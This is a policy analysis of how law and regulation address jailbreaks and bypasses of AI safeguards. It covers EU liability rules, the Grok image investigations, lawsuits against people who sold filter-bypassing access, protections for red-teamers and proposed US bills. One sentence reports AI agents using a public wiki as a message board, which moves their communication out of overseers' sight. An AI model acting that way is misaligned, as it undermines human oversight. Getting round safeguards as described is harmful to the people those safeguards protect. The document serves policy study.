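The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including software that customers use over the internet, but only applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon were both released in November, so they will probably stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes them substantially. Lawyers have long disputed whether the 1985 rules cover software.

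Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. This probably covers a teenager who rephrases a refused question, but not a criminal who spends 30 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. The criminal's victims may still have a claim. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer may owe less, or nothing, if the injured person was also at fault, so a user harmed by their own jailbreak is in a weaker position than a stranger harmed by someone else's.

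Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence is weak for jailbreaks, which testers find in hours or days. Manufacturers can usually also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but the directive removes this defence if the cause was a missing safety update and the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak of its hosted model and leaves it unfixed for months would therefore struggle to use this defence.

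Claimants often can't see inside a model, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A bank robbed with the help of a jailbroken model therefore can't claim under the directive. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and information as such doesn't count as a product, so the argument over harmful answers will continue in Europe too.

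### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest regulatory case so far involved safeguards so weak that users hardly needed a jailbreak. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children, simply by asking. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

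Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering illegal intimate images and child abuse material, and must remove such content quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases a court can order internet providers to block a site. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled.

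MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that Ofcom can pursue X but not Grok's developer, because the Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* adds that the act also limits Ofcom's powers over standalone chatbots. A developer could therefore offer the same image tool and weak safeguards in a separate app and face much less risk from the regulator.

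The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

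Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has yet ruled that X broke the law. When Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content in October, it had still not issued a provisional finding. On 3 December, Vergnolle treated the Commission's case as undecided. No final order has required the changes X has made so far, which include limits on manipulated images and stricter age checks for pornography after Ofcom raised a problem.

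The limits on Grok didn't hold reliably. Reuters found that it still produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still available on Grok's platform. Those images are weaker evidence that the new filters failed, because users may have made them before the filters changed.

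Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has dealt with circumvention directly by banning certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

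The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even when people try to circumvent the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The provider must also respond to bypasses that it observes or that others report, as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make such images, whether or not it has to circumvent any safeguards. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for private purposes, so criminal law has to deal with anyone who makes such images privately.

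This is close to a negligence standard, with the two central questions written into the statute. A provider can comply even though some jailbreak will always work. The difficult cases will involve open-weight image models. Retraining a model is probably a significant technical modification, but it is less clear whether installing a small add-on that somebody else trained counts as one.

### Suing the people who break safeguards

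Companies can also sue the attackers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, part of a group it later called Storm-2139, in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used API keys stolen from paying customers to reach its hosted AI services, bypassed the filters and sold access to others, whose output included sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It added claims under trademark, racketeering and state law. The court issued an injunction and let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more in the United States.

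The stolen keys made the case much easier, since nobody had authorised the group to use them. A customer who jailbreaks a model from their own account less clearly breaks either statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the computer fraud law just by using access they already have for a forbidden purpose. The copyright argument is also doubtful, because a jailbreak usually produces an answer without giving access to the model's code or weights. The company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract, but a contract claim is little use against someone who gave a false name.

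Even when a violation is clear, liability deters people only if they expect to face consequences. A seller who earns $20,000 and has a 1% chance of paying a $500,000 judgment faces an expected penalty of only $5,000. An American judgment is also hard to collect in Iran. Seizing a website works better because it doesn't depend on finding the owner. Lawsuits of this kind are probably most useful against businesses that sell jailbreaks, because such businesses have to be visible to customers. Closing one hinders novices but does little against a skilled attacker working alone or a group that a government protects.

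### Protecting honest testers

A well-intentioned tester may break the terms of service, send prohibited requests and get past a safeguard, just as a criminal would. US computer fraud law has no general exception for good intentions. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It was also written for security flaws, so a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not qualify. Researchers asked for an exemption from copyright law's ban on circumvention, but the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in 2024 because it thought their difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account bans.

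Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material carries the greatest legal risk, because a successful test can create an image that is illegal to make or possess. According to the introduction to the 2026 EU regulation, the new ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies. That protection depends on a defence in national law, so a tester would need to check the rules in each country.

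Bug bounties permit testing by the people they accept, on the developer's terms. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They would also promise not to close those people's accounts, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies. The second promise matters because a ban can end a research project without a lawsuit.

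A safe harbour for researchers can exclude many of the criminals who would claim to be researchers if it protects conduct instead of job titles. It could cover testers who use their own accounts, collect no more harmful material than they need to prove the flaw, report it promptly and delay publication. A thief who sells access with stolen keys would meet almost none of these conditions. Someone who seeks weapons instructions and reports the jailbreak afterwards is a harder case, because they still have what they learned. For the most dangerous subjects, it makes sense to require approval in advance.

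A voluntary promise also protects a tester only from the company that made it. Prosecutors could still bring charges, and a cloud company that hosts the same model could still sue, whereas a statute could bind all of them.

### Courts compared with fixed rules

Liability can adapt to new safeguards without a new law. A court can ask what a careful developer would have done at the time of the harm, whereas a rule written in 2023 might have required refusal training but not classifiers that read a model's activations. A court can also demand more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Developers therefore couldn't lower the legal standard by all relaxing their filters,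 as they could if it were based only on current practice.

This flexibility also makes the standard hard to know in advance. Two juries could disagree about whether the same classifier met it, and hindsight makes almost any successful jailbreak look easy to prevent. Developers may respond by blocking too much, because a person harmed by an answer can sue for a large sum, while the thousands of people wrongly refused mostly can't sue.

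Lawsuits are slow. Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his death, and OpenAI's models have changed many times since. A verdict can compensate a family and influence other companies, but it comes too late to get a jailbreak fixed while an attacker is using it.

The threat of damages is too small to deter developers from risking catastrophic harm, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected payment is $5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to spend more than $5 million on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available, though insurers have limits too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay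 for such risks before a catastrophe happens. The proposal addresses the right problem, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never occurred.

Claimants must also prove which model contributed to the harm. An attacker may have split the work among several hosted models, used an open-weight model on a private machine, or worked through an account whose provider kept no records. Disclosure orders don't help if the evidence no longer exists, and Anthropic's default 30-day retention period is far shorter than the years that may pass before a lawsuit begins.

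## Proposed combinations of regulation, safeguards and monitoring

Lawsuits usually come too late to stop an attack, and few current legal duties require anyone to check how hard a safeguard is to break. Several American proposals would address both problems by combining tests, penalties and a power to take models offline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much developers may decide for themselves.

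### Permission to release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would carry out the checks. Hashim and colleagues see the proposal as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the administration formalised a practice of government approval when it cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July. A statute could add published criteria and a right of appeal, neither of which the settlement over Fable 5 included.

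Approval works best against weaknesses that testers can find before launch. For example, a licensing authority could have held back GPT-5.5 until the UK AI Security Institute had checked its final safeguards.

But an approval reflects only what testers knew at the time, and attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks. The regulator would still need its power to block a model after launch, and it would need a rule about changes to filters. If every change required new approval, an urgent repair could wait for weeks while attackers used the jailbreak. It would be better to let developers tighten a filter at once and to require approval only when they loosen one substantially, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

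### Evaluators inside the company

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the bill on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

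SecureBio had only about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator inside the company could switch a model's classifiers off and on for months and see every repair. But evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may come to share the staff's view of what is safe, so it would make sense to rotate them.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and the government could stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have met that threshold, since much weaker models could do the same work. A universal jailbreak of a model that greatly helps novices make biological weapons probably would meet it.

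The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits cases such as OpenAI's agents using an Austrian wiki as a message board, but it is less clear how it applies to jailbreaks. If a criminal gets a model to break into a hospital's network, the user intended the attack but the developer didn't, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts. If the model only gives advice and the criminal does the hacking, the model may not have acted against the hospital at all. Congress could settle this by expressly covering circumvention and saying whether a developer that took reasonable care would still have to pay.

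Another part of the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. That has more to do with automated AI research than with jailbreaks.

Hashim thinks the draft's biggest weakness is that most measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency power would apply almost immediately. Open-weight models trail hosted ones by less than 18 months, so by the time the standards applied, people could probably download models as capable as today's best hosted ones.

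### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would leave more to developers and private specialists. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally signing on. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July version shows how such verification could work. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, an auditor would certify that a large developer follows its own safety framework. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A company that honestly described weak safeguards could pass the audit but should fail the verifier's assessment. Illinois's audits include no such assessment.

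Other provisions of the July version bear more directly on usage restrictions. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a report that developers would publish with each new frontier model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Developers could redact details of their risk-prevention mechanisms, so the public might learn which uses are forbidden but not how well the developer enforces those restrictions. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

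Developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident required no actual harm, so officials could learn of some failures before anyone was hurt.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favors private verifiers over government testing because the tests don't exist yet and specialists could compete to develop them. This argument is less convincing for jailbreaks than for other dangers, because Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the UK institute already test safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's policy blueprint, suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent. Verifiers also have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and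 pays them. The July bill would have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether auditors remained independent. Letting the regulator assign verifiers to developers would address the problem more directly.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a different draft from Senate negotiations in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. Under a duty of care, courts would decide how robust a safeguard must be and could raise the standard as defences improve. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which none of the three later proposals would do.

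None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they may meet resistance from the White House. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

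### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for a power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A power over training would apply earlier, to models that a company has not finished building.

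Blocking training can prevent a dangerous model from existing, and therefore from being stolen or published. It does not prevent jailbreaks of models already on sale, and the 60 to 90 days concern the company's own research. For released models, the useful parts of the plan are the assessments and testing. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, so a rule against every bypass would not fit the plan.

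| Proposal | Main requirement | Who tests | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Withhold approval or block |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release, or halt in an emergency |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Verification, without binding federal standards | Independent verification organisations | Block |
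| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and a slower pace of development | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Block risky training |

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the order against Fable 5, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Strict rules can help an established company that can afford lawyers and testers compete against newcomers that can't. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit most from the proposed rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm for them outside Anthropic.

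People who want more regulation complain of nearly the opposite, that Anthropic would make the rules too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

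Sacks's charge is partly justified for rules on jailbreaks. A legal minimum based on FAR.AI's test might require almost no extra work from Anthropic and a great deal from the developer of Grok. But such a rule would do the most good for the models with the weakest safeguards, so it could be worth having even if it benefits the company that proposes it.

The best reply to both complaints is to keep the decisions away from the companies. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and FAR.AI asks for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. Revenue thresholds like California's can spare small competitors much of the burden. Favouritism is also easier to detect in a public statute than in a partly secret settlement like the one over Fable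 5.

### A minimum standard for government purchases

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the safety of the whole industry depends greatly on its weakest models, because someone refused by one model will probably try others. Suppose 100 people each try four models, which independently refuse 95%, 95%, 60% and 50% of them. About 73 people will find at least one model that helps. Raising the refusal rate of the two strongest models to 99% lowers that number only to 71, while raising the rate of the two weakest to 90% lowers it to 27.

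A minimum standard such as FAR.AI's is therefore more valuable than further improving the best-guarded models. A government can introduce one without creating a new regulator by refusing to buy models that fail it. The rule would have to cover the version sold to the public, which attackers are far more likely to use. Otherwise, a developer could supply officials with a well-guarded model and leave the public one unchanged.

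Procurement gives a government leverage only over companies that want its business. A developer that earns $50 million a year from government contracts will probably comply with a requirement for better filters if they cost $10 million. When testers find a serious bypass, the government can suspend new purchases until the developer fixes it, which is much less disruptive than taking the model away from everyone.

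### Mandatory identity checks

Developers already check identities for some trusted access programmes, and a law could require such checks for the riskiest capabilities. Checking identities only when a user asks for penetration-testing tools or help with advanced virology would not affect most users. If one user in 200 needed such help, a service with 100 million users would check 500,000 people. Identity checks protect a capability only as well as the filters on the public version do, because someone who jailbreaks the public version can get the same help without being checked.

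Checking every customer's identity when they open an account would make bans harder to evade, but it would also take anonymity away from 100 million people, including those who ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner. A reasonable compromise would be to check identity only when someone asks for a high-risk capability or when an account repeatedly triggers the most serious filters. Some legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers, would then have to prove who they are, but that is a smaller burden than being banned.

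The checks need to be compulsory across the industry, or attackers will use a provider that doesn't require them. They could also cover people who rent computers to run the largest open-weight models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a rule would at least create a record of who rented the machines, though it wouldn't affect people who own enough hardware.

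### Protecting the likely targets

Governments can also make attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues for this general approach because controlling who has a capability gets harder as more developers acquire it. For example, if AI doubled the number of ransomware attempts on hospitals from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, but better backups and faster software updates halved the success rate from 2% to 1%, the number of successful attacks would stay at 20.

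In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers. Many already do so voluntarily, but a criminal can order from any company that doesn't. Governments can also watch for unusual outbreaks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. None of these measures depends on knowing which model gave the advice.

Protecting targets is expensive and takes years, and the organisations that need protection most are often the least able to pay for it. Some victims can't be made much safer in advance, such as a person whose photograph someone turns into a sexual image. Overly strict safeguards can also keep defenders from testing their own systems, so a programme to protect targets works much better alongside trusted access.

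### Models that the public never sees

Most usage restrictions concern customers. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models out of public view. A company can give its own staff or selected partners a model with far fewer restrictions than the public version. They could misuse that model without a jailbreak, and testing the public version does not show who has access to the less restricted one.

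The SAFE AI draft handles unreleased models best, because its evaluators would test them before internal use. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* reports that the July version of that bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict models used internally too. The inside evaluators and power over training that Amodei proposes would also cover unreleased models. A licence required only for release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself govern what a developer does beforehand. Procurement rules have the same weakness unless the government applies them to the special versions it uses, which may be the most dangerous ones.

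### How the proposals fare against different attackers

The ratings below are judgements about how much each proposal would hinder an attacker, on the generous assumption that officials write competent standards and have enough staff.

| Proposal | Novice | Skilled individual | Well-funded team | Switch to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | High | Moderate | Low | Can prevent US releases, but not foreign ones |
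| SAFE AI Act draft | High | Moderate | Low to moderate | Same, with most rules starting after 18 months |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Depends on the developer | Low to moderate | Low | Same as MONITOR |
| Amodei's plan | Moderate to high | Moderate | Low to moderate | Can prevent US training, but not foreign training |
| Procurement standard | High for models it covers | Low | Very low | Little effect |
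| Identity checks | High | Moderate | Low | Some effect on rented computers |
| Protecting targets | Moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate | Works just as well |

Any competent test would include the published jailbreaks that novices rely on. The revised FRONTIER Act does worse against novices because it sets no binding standard, so a developer could choose a weak one. Skilled individuals invent techniques that no test included, so the speed with which the developer notices and repairs a new jailbreak matters more against them. Resident evaluators could check how quickly it does both. A well-funded team can pay for thousands of attempts, buy or steal verified accounts, and run a large open model on its own machines. Evaluators might hinder such a team slightly by observing how a developer protects the model's weights from theft, but only protecting the targets would work equally well after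 the team had the model it wanted.

If an attacker is willing to switch to a Chinese open-weight model, the strictness of American licences matters only while those models lag behind American ones.

### Which elements depend on each other

A power to block models is risky without an agreed threshold for using it, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A threshold based on the severity of jailbreaks is of little use unless people report them. It therefore requires a reporting channel open to anyone who finds a jailbreak, legal protection for those who report one, and someone other than the developer to check its severity rating. CNAS's proposed incident process would provide much of this, and all of it could be introduced before a licensing regime exists.

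A minimum standard for robustness needs enough independent testers with access to both the public version of a model and one with the safeguards removed. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon were released a day apart in November. If CAISI had one team and each assessment took fifteen business days, one of the models would have had to wait three extra weeks or be released untested.

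Identity checks add little unless the developer also monitors accounts and bans people who misuse them. Liability depends on records, so a liability law should require companies to keep conversations their systems flagged as serious.

Approval and liability can also undermine each other. After an attack, a developer may argue that a government-approved model can't have been negligently designed. If the law accepted that as a complete defence, the developer would have less financial reason to look for new jailbreaks after launch or fix them. But developers would have less reason to cooperate with the testers if courts disregarded approval entirely. A workable rule would treat approval as evidence of reasonable care at the time of release, but would not protect a developer that later learned of a serious jailbreak and didn't fix it.
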